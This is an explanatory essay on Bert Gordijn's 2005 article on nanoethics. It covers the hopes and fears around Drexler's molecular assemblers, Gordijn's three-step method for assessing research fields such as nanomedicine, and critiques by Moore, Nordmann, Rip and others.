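# Bert Gordijn's "Nanoethics: From Utopian Dreams and Apocalyptic Nightmares towards a more Balanced View"

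## Why did Gordijn think the nanotechnology debate had gone wrong?

Nanotechnology is the study, making and use of structures with at least one dimension of 100 nanometres or less (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). In the early 2000s, some writers expected it to end hunger, disease and even death, while others expected it to wipe out life on Earth. The Dutch ethicist Bert Gordijn thought both groups were arguing badly. In *Nanoethics*, Gordijn (2005) explained why and proposed a three-step method for assessing one field of research at a time, but gave no verdict on nanotechnology itself.

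Gordijn then worked in medical ethics at the Radboud University Medical Centre in Nijmegen. He holds doctorates in philosophy and bioethics, according to the ADAPT Centre's *Bert Gordijn*, a profile from an Irish research centre. He later became director of the Institute of Ethics at Dublin City University. He presented an earlier version of the article to UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), which first examined the subject at a special session in Rio de Janeiro in December 2003. The Foresight Institute's *Nanoethics paper*, a short online notice of his presentation, quotes his opening claim that judgements about a technology had hardly ever diverged so far. It also quotes a commentator, Daniel Moore, who thought this "the completely wrong way to think about ethical issues". The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* received the manuscript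 in March 2004 and published it in December 2005.

Gordijn distinguishes three meanings that the word "nanotechnology" had at the time. The broadest covers any technology on a scale smaller than microtechnology. The narrowest, which he quotes from a set of safety guidelines, covers only the ability to program and manipulate matter with molecular precision and to scale the results up to products of any size. The 100-nanometre definition falls between these two. He thinks most nanotechnologists had adopted it, and the US government used it in its funding programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative. A very thin coating or a tiny particle in a face cream counts as nanotechnology under that definition but not under the narrowest one. The dreams and nightmares mostly concerned nanotechnology in the narrowest sense.

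### One machine behind the hopes and the fears

Norio Taniguchi of the Science University of Tokyo coined the term "nanotechnology" in the early 1970s, as Gordijn and Cutter recount in *In Pursuit of Nanoethics* (2014). The American engineer Eric Drexler made it widely known with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for a general audience.

The book centres on the molecular assembler, a hypothetical programmable machine that builds objects molecule by molecule and could copy itself. Drexler combined two older ideas. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out that a machine would need a constructor, a computer and a program to reproduce, with the surrounding material supplying its parts. The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in a 1959 lecture that the principles of physics do not rule out moving things atom by atom. An assembler is a von Neumann machine that uses atoms and molecules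 as its parts.

Production would go like this:

1. Someone programs an assembler with the design of a structure. Its computer directs it to hold molecules in the right positions, so that they react where the design requires. In principle it can make any chemically stable structure.
2. A single assembler would take ages to build a car this way, so it first builds a copy of itself.
3. The copies make further copies, and the number grows exponentially. If every machine makes one copy per round, thirty rounds turn one assembler into more than a billion.
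4. The operators stop the copying, reprogram the assemblers for specialised jobs and set them to work together on the car.

If all of this works, goods become cheap, and manufacturing becomes clean because the machines reuse leftover molecules. Food is also just molecules in a certain arrangement, so assemblers could make it and end hunger. By the same reasoning, disease, old age and injury are unwanted arrangements of atoms that a machine could correct. Gordijn found writers who expected nanomachines to clear fatty deposits from the bloodstream and fight off viruses. Others wanted to rebuild the cells of healthy people so that no known pathogen could harm them. Another hope was "uploading", in which nanomachines would scan a brain atom by atom so that a computer could run its contents as software. Supporters of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope of reviving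 them, looked to nanotechnology to repair the damage that freezing does. Gordijn also records an expectation that people with perfect bodies and flawless brains would live together in harmony.

One fear was that a software fault could prevent the copying from stopping at step 4. The number of assemblers would keep growing, and if they could use living matter as raw material, they would consume the biosphere. This "grey goo" scenario requires both conditions, because runaway machines that needed a special feedstock would soon run out of it. People could also use assemblers to do harm deliberately. Drexler pointed out that devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would take masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, whereas a single replicating speck of ordinary elements could destroy all life. "With assemblers," he wrote, "we will be able to remake our world or destroy it." Other writers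 worried that a sudden flood of cheap goods would disrupt economies, or that cameras and microphones too small to see would let a dictator watch a whole population.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the most serious of these risks to public attention in a *Wired* article in 2000. Joy had read *Engines of Creation* and was worried, as the science writer Philip Ball noted in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*. He was concerned about accidental grey goo and about who would own assemblers. Governments had largely developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, but private companies would want to build assemblers for profit, and governments would then struggle to keep them away from criminals and terrorists. By Ball's account, the alarm soon spread to politics, with lobbying groups calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology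 and the British science minister admitting that his worries centred on grey goo. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a laboratory, brought the idea to an even larger audience.

### Does each camp look at only one side?

Gordijn makes three separate claims about what went wrong. First, each camp looks at only one side of the technology. Second, many of the visions, both hopeful and fearful, rest on an obsolete conception of nanotechnology that centres on self-copying assemblers. Third, the resulting polarisation could lead to conflict and to a backlash, meaning a public reaction out of proportion to the technology's actual harms. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

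The charge of one-sidedness fits some of the writers Gordijn cites. He draws on Robert Freitas, who wrote *Nanomedicine*, for medical wonders and on Joy for dangers. But the charge does not fit Drexler, whose book inspired both camps. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explained that he had sketched a worst case because he feared that the public would fall for the benefits and ignore the downsides. The charge also does not fit the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Transhumanist FAQ* Gordijn cites for both the promise of uploading and the threat of grey goo.

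Some of the most extreme forecasts came from people who had considered both the benefits and the risks and concluded that both were enormous. Asking them for more balance would probably not change their minds. Their readers may have been more one-sided than they were. Drexler recalled that he had expected his worst case to cause some discomfort, but had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the popular picture of the field.

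### Is the picture obsolete?

Gordijn has better evidence that the picture was out of date. He reports two objections to assemblers. The first, raised by some sceptics including the chemist Richard Smalley, is that building one is physically impossible. Gordijn treats that dispute as undecided. He relies more on the second objection, that nanotechnology does not need self-copying machines, because Drexler himself had changed his mind on this point.

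Drexler announced the change in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix. Gordijn probably added the reference while revising, since the paper came out after he had submitted his manuscript. Phoenix and Drexler argued that desktop-sized factories with nanoscale parts could do molecular manufacturing more simply and efficiently than self-copying machines. Drexler now had in mind a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, about as mobile as a desktop printer. With such machines, nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed to build a runaway replicator. Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction", though he said that no physical law forbids it.

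Dropping grey goo removes one kind of accident but does nothing about deliberate misuse. The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported that Drexler now saw nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, that he considered powerful non-replicating weapons a far more serious danger. The second statement was much closer to his view. Phoenix and Drexler warned that their factories could produce potent new weapons, and Drexler thought the chief danger lay in what people would choose to do with the technology while states and companies competed.

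The hopes also survive, since a factory that builds with molecular precision could still make cheap goods and medical machines. This is a problem for Gordijn, who reports the warning about weapons yet concludes that the disagreement between dreamers and doomsayers seems to rest on an outdated conception. On Phoenix and Drexler's account, most of that disagreement could continue with factories in place of assemblers.

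His argument is stronger when he compares the visions with what laboratories were doing. Researchers were making nanotubes, nanoparticles, quantum dots and similar structures, either by scaling down existing techniques such as photolithography or by using chemistry to build from the bottom up. They had in mind uses such as water treatment, textiles, cosmetics and drug delivery. None of this needs an assembler, so the grey goo scenario doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund a new water filter.

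Even so, some of the fears had little to do with assemblers. In its later recommendations on nanotechnology, COMEST asked for public debate on surveillance by tiny cameras and on tracers that a satellite positioning system could locate. In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a global moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles because their effects on health and the environment were uncertain. This drastic demand concerned the kind of nanotechnology that researchers were actually working on.

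### Did polarisation lead to a backlash?

Gordijn warns several times that polarisation leads to conflict or backlash, but he offers no evidence, such as an earlier case or a survey. He also does not explain how a quarrel among visionaries would turn the public against a product such as a better water filter. He adds only that a sudden accident could set off a disproportionate reaction if ethical debate starts too late.

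Chris Toumey, who studied the histories of recombinant DNA and cold fusion, argued that negative stories about nanotechnology could quickly become dominant under conditions including polarised and exaggerated debate and widening differences in power and wealth. The geographer Philip Macnaghten describes this argument in his review of research on public opinion, a chapter in Gordijn and Cutter's collection. The British government and research funders, mindful of their bruising experience with genetically modified food, set up public discussions of nanotechnology while most of the products were still years away.

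Surveys in the years after the article showed no such reaction. Canadian and US academics who pooled the existing surveys in 2009 found that people who saw greater benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw greater risks by three to one. Pacific Standard's report on their analysis, *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech*, noted that there had been no sustained popular outcry. But 44% of those surveyed were unsure, which the academics took as a sign that opinion could easily shift.

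Europeans were still mostly optimistic about nanotechnology fifteen years later. Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports interviews from September and October 2024. In every EU country, more than half of respondents expected nanotechnology to have a positive effect on life over the next twenty years, from 54% in Romania to 90% in Sweden. In Austria, 68% expected good effects from nanotechnology, but only 43% expected them from biotechnology and genetic engineering, and another 43% expected bad effects. Optimism about nanotechnology had dropped by 15 to 17 percentage points since 2021 in Lithuania, Portugal, Estonia and Latvia, but the drop may not be real because the pollsters had changed their interviewing method in all four countries.

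People are warier when the question concerns a product they might buy. *Regulatory assessment of nano-enabled health products in public health interest*, a position paper from scientific advisers to the French medicines agency, summarises a 2020 study by the European Chemicals Agency. The share of people who knew that products on sale contain nanomaterials had risen from 43% in 2005 to 65% in 2020. But when people knew that a product contained a nanomaterial, 62% considered it less safe than one without. This wariness may be sensible while the long-term effects remain uncertain, but it falls well short of a backlash.

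Macnaghten doubts that surveys of this kind measure much. Their designers tend to assume that people care mainly about risks and benefits, and many respondents barely know the word "nanotechnology", so they may have no settled attitude. In longer group discussions, participants liked the idea of new medicines and environmental uses but distrusted the motives of industry and government, and they wanted to know who would gain and who would be in control. They became more doubtful that the research would serve good purposes when they learned how much money was going into it. If a backlash comes, distrust of institutions seems a more likely cause than an argument about assemblers.

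Gordijn only spoke of a risk, and a risk can be real without coming true. The early public discussions may even have helped to reduce it. Drexler's 2004 account gives some support to the milder part of Gordijn's claim, about conflict. Drexler wrote that denial and polarisation had hindered both research and discussion. He said that efforts to separate other fields from the fear of grey goo had led to false scientific denials of his original ideas. But Drexler was a party to that dispute, and his opponents would have described it differently.

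### The debate nine years later

In 2014 Gordijn and Cutter looked back at how the debate had developed. They wrote that Drexler's early vision seemed to have lost its central place, and that most scientists in the field were not trying to develop universal self-copying assemblers. They also found on Google Scholar that "nanoethics" first appeared in the title of a scientific publication in 2004. Three years later the subject had its own journal, which they credit with helping to turn "somewhat distraught early reflections" into a more sophisticated debate.

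Inflated claims continued all the same. Enthusiasts now predicted that nanotechnology would converge with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and that people could and should use the combination to enhance human performance significantly. The publications that Gordijn and Cutter cite for this date from 2003 and 2004, before the original article appeared, so they are weak evidence that the trend continued. They are better evidence about why the debate went wrong. As Gordijn and Cutter describe them, these predictions did not depend on assemblers, so an outdated picture of the technology cannot explain them.

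## How does his three-step method work?

In Gordijn's view, the further development of a research field is ethically desirable only if three conditions hold:

1. The objectives of the research are worth striving for. If they aren't, people are pursuing something worthless or harmful, or developing technology for its own sake.
2. The research will actually help to achieve those objectives. If it won't, the effort, intelligence and resources that people put into it go to waste.
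3. The ethical problems that come with developing and applying the research are "justifiable or surmountable". If they are neither, good aims and good prospects do not make the research acceptable.

If a field fails any of these conditions, Gordijn thinks the only logical response is to adapt the research or even halt it.

He breaks the conditions down into six questions. Three belong to the first step: which field is under assessment, what its objectives are, and whether they are worth pursuing. The second step has one question, whether the research will achieve its objectives. The third has two, what ethical problems arise and whether anyone can overcome them. His main example is nanomedicine, the use of nanotechnology in medicine.

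### What is the research for?

Gordijn complains that the debate had "specialized in generalizing". He lists seven fields that an assessor might consider separately, including nanoelectronics, medicine, energy and the environment, and security. A brain implant that improves memory, a filter that recycles water and a hidden surveillance device have different purposes and raise different problems, so one verdict on all three would not be very useful. He adds in a footnote that finer divisions may be necessary.

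A single field can also have several objectives. Gordijn finds two groups of them in nanomedicine. The traditional objectives are better prevention, diagnosis and treatment of disease. The second group concerns human enhancement, the use of technology to improve healthy people's capacities, such as memory, senses or cognitive skills.

Gordijn accepts the traditional objectives as "by and large valuable" without defending them. He thinks enhancement looks attractive at first sight, but he raises three doubts about it. First, nobody has a clear criterion for telling an improvement from a neutral change or a change for the worse. For example, a perfect memory might not be an improvement for someone who could never forget a humiliation. Second, enhancement could lead to medicalisation, in which people come to see normal features as defects that need medical attention. Third, health care is short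 of resources, and it is doubtful whether enhancement should have priority. He concludes that the appeal of enhancement is questionable.

Ideally, he says, a society would discuss its needs and purposes before choosing which technologies to develop. He admits that this often does not happen. Technology can seem to develop by itself, and it can change what people want. He still thinks it is imperative to reflect on the goals in advance.

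### Will the research succeed?

Nobody can predict scientific advances in detail or with certainty. But Gordijn thinks an assessor can often use the scientific literature to give a well-argued estimate of how likely a field is to reach its objectives.

Gordijn thinks nanomedicine will very likely bring better diagnosis and new treatments, because researchers had already made advances in diagnosis, implants, cancer therapy and drug targeting (steering a drug towards the tissue that needs it). He knew of no such progress towards enhancement. Diagnosis and therapy therefore pass the first two steps, while enhancement faces problems at both.

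The evidence against enhancement is rather thin here. If few researchers have tried to do something, a lack of published progress is weak evidence that they couldn't. Gordijn also wants ethical reflection to start as early as possible, when there is the least literature to consult. An assessor will then often have to answer "we don't know", and Gordijn does not explain what should follow from that answer.

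### What could go wrong, and can anyone prevent it?

The ethical problems also differ from field to field. Gordijn contrasts a coating that helps the body accept a prosthesis with a mosquito net that prevents infections and a chip that reads a person's genome. He observes that the debate had mostly been about risks. Other writers had discussed fairness, privacy, respect for nature and "playing God", but usually without linking them to a particular line of research.

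In the third step, Gordijn outlines how people could manage risk in any field instead of listing the problems that nanomedicine raises. Researchers would study the nature, size and probability of the risks, and their results might suggest feasible ways of dealing with them. He does not name any risk of a drug-carrying particle or say whether doctors could control it, so he never reaches an overall verdict on nanomedicine, not even on the diagnosis and therapy that passed the first two steps.

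Risk is an odd choice for Gordijn's only illustration, given his complaint that it had dominated the debate. In *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, the philosopher Arianna Ferrari (2010) later found a strong tendency across much of the field to treat risk as the only issue and to recast other problems, such as fair distribution and enhancement, as questions of risk. The genome chip shows why this is too narrow. Risk research could estimate how often such a chip would give a wrong reading or how often the data would leak, but it could not settle whether an employer or an insurer has any right to see the result.

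### Where are the gaps?

Gordijn's conditions apply to a field as a whole, but a field can have several objectives, and some may meet the conditions better than others. In nanomedicine, one group of objectives does well and the other, enhancement, does badly. Gordijn does not say what follows from a mixed result. The natural reading is that researchers should adapt the field by dropping enhancement and keeping the rest. This is easy if different people work on the two groups of objectives, but much harder if the same discovery serves both.

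In the third step, the condition also doesn't match the question meant to test it. The condition is that ethical problems be justifiable or surmountable, but the question is only whether they are surmountable, and Gordijn adds that it seems objectionable to continue if they are not. Chemotherapy, for example, would meet the condition but fail the test. Doctors cannot eliminate its side effects, so in that sense the problem is not surmountable, but most people think the treatment is justified when it offers a good chance of survival and the patient agrees to it.

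A charitable reader could resolve part of this by noting that Gordijn, when he discusses risk, describes the ethical problem as a disproportion between benefits and risks, not as the risk itself. On that description, doctors "surmount" the problem of chemotherapy once the benefits are large enough. But this reading doesn't obviously work for problems such as privacy, where a person may have a right that a large benefit to others doesn't override.

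Gordijn also sets no threshold for how probable success must be. He says it seems pointless to push research forward if its objectives are unachievable or very unlikely to be achieved. Many people would say that a project with a one-in-twenty chance of curing a common cancer is very unlikely to succeed, yet it could be a better use of money than one that is certain to produce a slightly better bandage. To compare the two, an assessor has to consider both how valuable success would be and how likely it is, but Gordijn considers these in separate steps and never combines them.

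Gordijn also gives no rule for weighing benefits against harms. If a new particle would save a thousand patients and injure fifty factory workers, an assessor following his method would know that the injuries need a justification, but not what counts as one or whether it matters that the patients and the workers are different people.

No accepted formula exists, and it would be unfair to demand one from an article about how to frame a debate. An orderly list of questions can still help. Two people who disagree about a memory implant, for example, could go through the six questions and discover that they agree about its prospects and safety but not about its value. But Gordijn goes further and says that using the method "results in a rational and systematic assessment" of whether further development is desirable. For hard cases, the six questions will not produce such an assessment unless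 the assessor supplies the missing rules.

### Is the method neutral about values?

In a footnote, Gordijn writes that his method "does not presuppose a specific axiological or normative theory", meaning a theory of what is valuable or of what people ought to do. This is a fair description of the six questions. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters and someone who thinks that some rights outweigh any benefit can both ask whether an objective is worth striving for, though they will give different answers.

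It isn't a fair description of his own answers about enhancement. He says there are no criteria for what counts as an improvement. But someone who cares only about happiness has a criterion, and so does someone who thinks a change is an improvement whenever a well-informed person wants it. Gordijn may mean that people do not agree on a criterion. If so, he is counting disagreement against an objective, which favours conventional aims over new ones. He approves of therapy without asking for an agreed criterion of health, although people also disagree about what counts as health.

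His other two doubts also depend on values. In raising the worry about medicalisation, Gordijn assumes that something is lost when people come to see normal features as defects. In arguing from scarce resources, he seems to assume that treating the sick comes before improving the healthy. Someone who wanted the most benefit for the money would compare the results of each. Many readers will share his view on both points, and he may well be right, but his conclusions come from his values and not from the three-step method.

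Gordijn raises medicalisation in the first step, where it counts against the objective before anyone has asked about remedies. But it is a side effect of enhancement, so it would fit more naturally among the ethical problems in the third step, where supporters could argue that good regulation would prevent it or that the benefits would justify it. Two assessors with the same facts and the same worry could therefore reach different verdicts by considering it in different steps.

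### Daniel Moore's objections

The Foresight Institute quoted only one line of Daniel Moore's criticism. The full text, *Superficial consideration of nanoethics*, is a blog post from 1 January 2005 about the earlier version that Gordijn had prepared for UNESCO. That version's six steps are essentially the same six questions, in the same order, that Gordijn groups into three steps in the published article.

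Several of Moore's complaints no longer apply, or apply less, to the published text, but the differences between the two versions do not show that Moore influenced it. The journal had received the manuscript ten months before Moore wrote, and Gordijn revised it for publication in September 2005.

Moore thought Gordijn gave far too much space to Drexler's theories and put actual research in a footnote. In the published article, Gordijn calls Drexler's early picture obsolete and describes current research in the main text.

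Moore also asked why an assessor should consider only a technology's objectives and not its unintended side effects. The third condition includes side effects, since it covers any ethical problem that accompanies the research or its application. Even the earlier version had a step about ethical problems, which Moore called "the meat of the matter". A fairer complaint is that side effects come late in the sequence and get little discussion.

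Moore objected to the order of the questions, because he thought people should settle whether the objectives are desirable long before they choose a field to assess. Gordijn concedes much of this in a footnote about discussing social needs first, although he does not rearrange the steps. Moore also dismissed the question of whether the research will succeed, because he considered it a matter of logistics. Gordijn has a reasonable answer, since wasting talent and money that could have done some good elsewhere is an ethical matter.

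The objection to dividing the field is harder to answer. Moore calls the division "cookie-cutter" and warns that it would dilute the central issues that arise once people can alter atomic and genetic structures. Gordijn's best defence is that examining a single application closely can reveal problems that a general discussion misses. Gordijn and Cutter later argued similarly that threats to privacy are ancient when described in general terms, but that new features are more likely to appear in a specific use.

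But some effects may appear only when people consider several fields together. An implant, a genetic change and a drug might each be acceptable, while a society that used all of them might change in ways that no separate assessment had considered. Some writers distinguish nanotechnology, a single programme with a shared vision, from nanotechnologies, the particular applications. Ferrari stresses that the two continually shape each other. An assessor who looks only at applications could also miss the vision that helps determine which applications receive attention. Gordijn's method does not rule out a second, wider assessment, but he does not provide for one.

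Moore's best-known objection is to the word "surmountable". He took the last question to mean "how do we skirt by ethical issues", and replied that ethics should guide research instead of being something to get around. The published article partly answers this objection. Gordijn says that a field may have to stop if it fails a condition, and he starts by asking whether its goals are good, so ethics does more than remove obstacles to research. But he keeps the wording of the last question, and his only example, risk management, is about finding ways to continue.

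### Did Gordijn use the method again?

Gordijn returned to the subject in two later publications, but neither is a clear test of the method. In *Converging NBIC Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2006), he examined plans to enhance people through converging technologies. Supporters had predicted results including "world peace" and "universal prosperity". In the abstract, Gordijn asks whether the project is really new and whether its prospects justify optimism, but he does not mention the three steps.

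The question about prospects resembles the second step. Gordijn notes, for example, that direct links between brains would require a much better understanding of how the brain forms thoughts. But none of the six questions is about novelty.

Gordijn had a better opportunity to apply the method in his chapter on the ethics of nanomedicine in ten Have's *Nanotechnologies, ethics and politics* (2007), a UNESCO collection. He repeats his advice to concentrate on one field, citing the 2005 article, but does not go through the three steps. Instead, he sorts the ethical problems by whether he expects them to arise in the short, medium or long term. He also says that nanomedicine is not really a specific field but a vast array of research projects, which Robert Freitas had divided into ninety-six subcategories. If so, "nanomedicine" is too broad an answer to the method's first question.

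The chapter supplies some of what was missing from the third step. Gordijn discusses the health effects of nanoparticles, which can reach almost every part of the body and tend to be more reactive because their surface is large relative to their volume. Researchers cannot simply extrapolate from larger particles, so they need to study each category separately. They might then replace a dangerous particle with a safer one or reduce people's exposure to it. He also says that medical applications must meet two norms, informed consent and proportionality between risks and benefits. Proportionality gives an assessor a standard for deciding whether a risk is justified, but still no way to measure the risk.

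His discussion of diagnosis comes closest to showing how a field might be adapted. He calls diagnosis and therapy "fundamentally desirable", but adds that a test can do more harm than good when no treatment exists, because a person may learn of a disposition to a disease that doctors cannot prevent or cure. He therefore recommends that, where possible, developers aim new tests at diseases that doctors can already prevent or cure. He immediately sees a difficulty with this, because diagnosing an incurable disease is often the first step towards a cure. In 2005 he accepted the objective without argument, but these problems show that it needs a good deal of argument.

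Gordijn also treats enhancement differently in ten Have's collection, where he expects nanomedicine to shift towards it "slowly but surely" once the work on disease has produced solid results. Tissue engineering, for instance, uses scaffolds on which cells grow into new tissue. Better scaffolds would help doctors restore a damaged organ, and the same technique might eventually improve a healthy one. Adapting the field would therefore take more than a change of aims, because researchers could give up enhancement as an objective and still make it possible.

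Gordijn now treats medicalisation as one of the ethical problems that enhancement would cause, and he turns the shortage of money into an argument about justice. If only the rich could buy better cognitive abilities, the distribution of goods would become even more unequal. Giving everyone access would avoid this injustice, so the problem is surmountable in principle. But he thinks the unequal outcome is far more probable because nobody is likely to pay for the whole population.

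The chapter also discusses how these technologies might affect human nature, a subject Moore had missed. Gordijn asks which alterations would make people no longer human and whether it would be desirable for the species to change in this way, but he leaves both questions open.

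## Should ethicists discuss technologies that may never exist?

Gordijn wanted better-informed assessments to replace visions based on an outdated picture of nanotechnology. Two years later, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised the more basic objection that even an up-to-date picture of a future machine describes something that doesn't exist and perhaps never will. He called arguing for or against such machines "speculative ethics" and thought it wasted ethicists' effort.

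### How does an "if" turn into a "then"?

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, described a pattern of argument that he found in many debates about future technology. His clearest example concerns life extension:

1. A writer supposes that science might one day extend human life indefinitely.
2. The writer draws a consequence. If people could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder.
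3. The consequence is so serious that it seems to demand attention now.
4. The "if" drops out of sight. Anyone who doubts that the research can succeed within a relevant time now looks complicit in murder, and everyone has a duty to support it, however remote its chances.

Nordmann accepts the conditional in the first two steps as "perfectly legitimate", but objects when people then treat a doubtful future as if it had already arrived. He partly constructed the extreme conclusion himself, though. He quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research against ageing, who saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. In a 2008 reply, the philosopher Rebecca Roache noted that Nordmann does not attribute the charge of complicity to de Grey or anyone else.

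People can also lose sight of the "if" when they extend a trend. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which Nordmann quotes, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. Assuming similar progress, the workshop projected a speed close to natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that such a trend would continue. His better objection was that the patients were spelling words by concentrating hard, and he saw no path from there to a machine that transmits thoughts. A device could match the speed of speech without reading anyone's mind, so even a correct projection would not have shown that mind-reading was near.

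He thinks this habit encourages credulity, because people start to believe in a technology when they hear others debating its ethics. It also uses up ethical concern, which he considers scarce. While ethicists worried about machines that read thoughts, they paid less attention to deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes already controlled patients' tremors and could alter their moods.

Nordmann's other complaint is that nobody has a standpoint from which to judge a radically altered humanity. He finds appeals to a fixed human nature historically implausible. Present-day values seem irrelevant if the change will eliminate them, and leaving everything to future people means giving up on ethics. This is the weakest part of his case, because people often make choices for descendants whose values may differ from theirs, such as when deciding where to bury nuclear waste. Roache thought the problem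 arguably did not exist.

Nordmann does not want people to ignore the future. He contrasts speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He also welcomes thought experiments. Asking whether you would choose your own body and mind can teach you something about yourself, as long as nobody mistakes the question for a forecast.

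### What did the critics want instead?

In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, found a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology policy, agreed with Nordmann that the ethics had gone too far ahead.

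Defenders of speculation argued that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that time spent on one question is not available for another. In nanomedicine, they said, ethicists were discussing what would happen when new tests revealed diseases that doctors could not treat, but more data would not improve diagnosis unless researchers could link the data to a disease. Meanwhile, few ethicists were studying remote monitoring, which seemed likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

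Nordmann and Rip proposed two remedies. First, they wanted ethicists to examine the quality of promises, because hardly anyone had an incentive to check them or hold people to account for them. A promised technology can be physically possible but not technically feasible, or benefit one person but not society. They suggested starting with how scientists, university press offices and the media describe nanotechnology. Second, they wanted ethicists to discuss particular nanotechnologies instead of "nanotechnology" in general, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors raise different questions.

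Both remedies are sensible, but the argument that speculation takes attention away from more pressing subjects needs more evidence. Nordmann and Rip show that some important subjects received little attention, but not that speculation was the reason, or that someone who stopped writing about mind-reading would have taken up remote monitoring. Ethicists' attention to nanotechnology had also grown enormously in six years. By Nordmann and Rip's own account, the promises surrounding nanotechnology had attracted ethicists to the subject, so some of that attention might never have existed without them.

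### What did the defenders of speculation reply?

Roache accepted that ethicists should use their time well, but denied that this was a reason to avoid speculation. She argued that they should work on whatever would most promote what is valuable, which is not always the most current or most probable issue. In her view, a ban on speculation would rule out some of the most important projects in ethics and leave scientists without ethical guidance about where their work should lead. She added that a sufficiently terrible outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is highly unlikely.

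This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't remove the need for reality checks. Ethicists who want to do the most good still have to know whether a scenario has a one-in-ten chance of happening or practically none. Roache's principle is the reason this estimate matters, and Nordmann and Rip's first remedy is a way to improve it.

The German philosopher Armin Grunwald offered a compromise in 2010. He agreed that much nanoethics was speculative, but thought that ethicists could still learn from visions if they stopped treating them as predictions. He called this work "explorative philosophy" and distinguished it from applied ethics, which helps people make particular decisions. In a later chapter, Grunwald examines how much ethics depends on assumptions about the future and on knowing how well founded those assumptions are. A philosopher exploring brain implants, for example, might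 ask what people mean by an improved memory and what anyone knows about the prospects. The answers could be useful even if nobody ever built the implant, but they would not justify a law about it.

Others have defended speculation. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, argued that it can help people notice values and raise questions they would otherwise miss. Urueña (2022) also considered anticipation necessary, but wanted a wide range of people to scrutinise how plausible and desirable the imagined futures are.

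### Where does Gordijn stand?

Gordijn proposed something close to both of Nordmann and Rip's remedies four years before they did. The second step of his method is to ask whether research will reach its objectives, which is a check on promises. His advice to assess one field at a time is very similar to their advice about nanotechnologies in the plural.

But Gordijn asks whether an objective is worth pursuing before he asks whether it is feasible, so he raised his ethical doubts about human enhancement before he discussed the lack of progress towards it. Nordmann would have started with the lack of progress, and might have stopped there. Starting with feasibility would save effort when an objective is plainly out of reach, but a society that discusses only feasible aims may never decide which aims it wants researchers to make feasible.

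Gordijn's call for early reflection can also conflict with checking promises, as his later work shows. In 2007 he worried about tests for untreatable diseases. Nordmann uses this worry as an example of "if and then", because he thinks it flatters researchers by taking their future diagnostic powers for granted. The criticism is a little harsh, since doctors already had tests for some incurable diseases and the dilemma was real. But Gordijn had expected nanomedicine to improve diagnosis because of the progress already made, and Nordmann and Rip's point about linking data to disease shows that he needed to look more closely at what had been achieved.

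### Can people learn more from a quarrel than from balance?

Gordijn feared polarisation and hoped that better assessments would reduce it. Rip had already given reasons to doubt that they would in a 2007 article with the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra. Rip and Swierstra found that people argue about new technologies in recurring patterns, and that few of the arguments about nanotechnology were unique to it.

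Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, summarise some of these patterns. People disagree about whether anyone can steer a technology or whether it will arrive regardless, and they cite past inventions as grounds for both confidence and caution. Some expect morals to adapt to the new technology, while others see that as a threat. Promoters also change their story to suit the audience, telling investors that nanotechnology is revolutionary and worried citizens that it just makes things smaller and faster.

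Swierstra and Rip also noticed that critics of a promised benefit doubt that it will arrive, say that it will cost too much, or deny that it is a benefit. These three objections correspond closely to Gordijn's three conditions, so his method organizes arguments that people were already having. This is useful but gives little reason to expect agreement. For example, many deaf people objected to cochlear implants, which provide a form of hearing, because they had a language and a culture of their own and did not need a cure. Yet the implants would seem to pass Gordijn's first step easily, since they serve a traditional medical aim.

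Swierstra and Rip therefore doubted that debate would end in consensus. They compared it to an arena, where some win and others lose, and thought that any agreement would be temporary. But even people fighting for their own interests need public support, so they have to give reasons and answer their opponents. They can learn more from this struggle than from a search for common ground.

The dispute about nanoparticles gives this view some support. When the ETC Group called for a moratorium in 2003, the debate became bitter, and some people questioned the critics' right to speak. In 2004 the reinsurance company Swiss Re published a report on the unknown risks. Funders then paid for more research, and governments began to consider regulation. The ETC Group's one-sided demand had helped draw attention to a neglected question. However, Swierstra and Rip say the quarrel ended when Swiss Re's report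 was widely accepted, so sober assessment mattered too.

A balanced discussion also failed to calm at least one dispute. In 2003, Greenpeace UK published a report that discussed nanotechnology's opportunities as well as its risks. Two supporters of the technology, one of them the head of an industry association, called the report misleading propaganda and a form of "industrial terrorism". According to Swierstra and Rip, these critics were reacting more to Greenpeace's reputation than to what it had written.

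A calm debate can have its own faults. Shelley-Egan and De Jong look back at DEEPEN, a European research project (2006–2009) in which Shelley-Egan took part. Its members found that talk about "responsible development" had become a conversation everyone could join, but it never led to a decision with winners and losers. People listened politely, but they played down what was at stake and were less likely to discover an ethical problem serious enough to stop the research.

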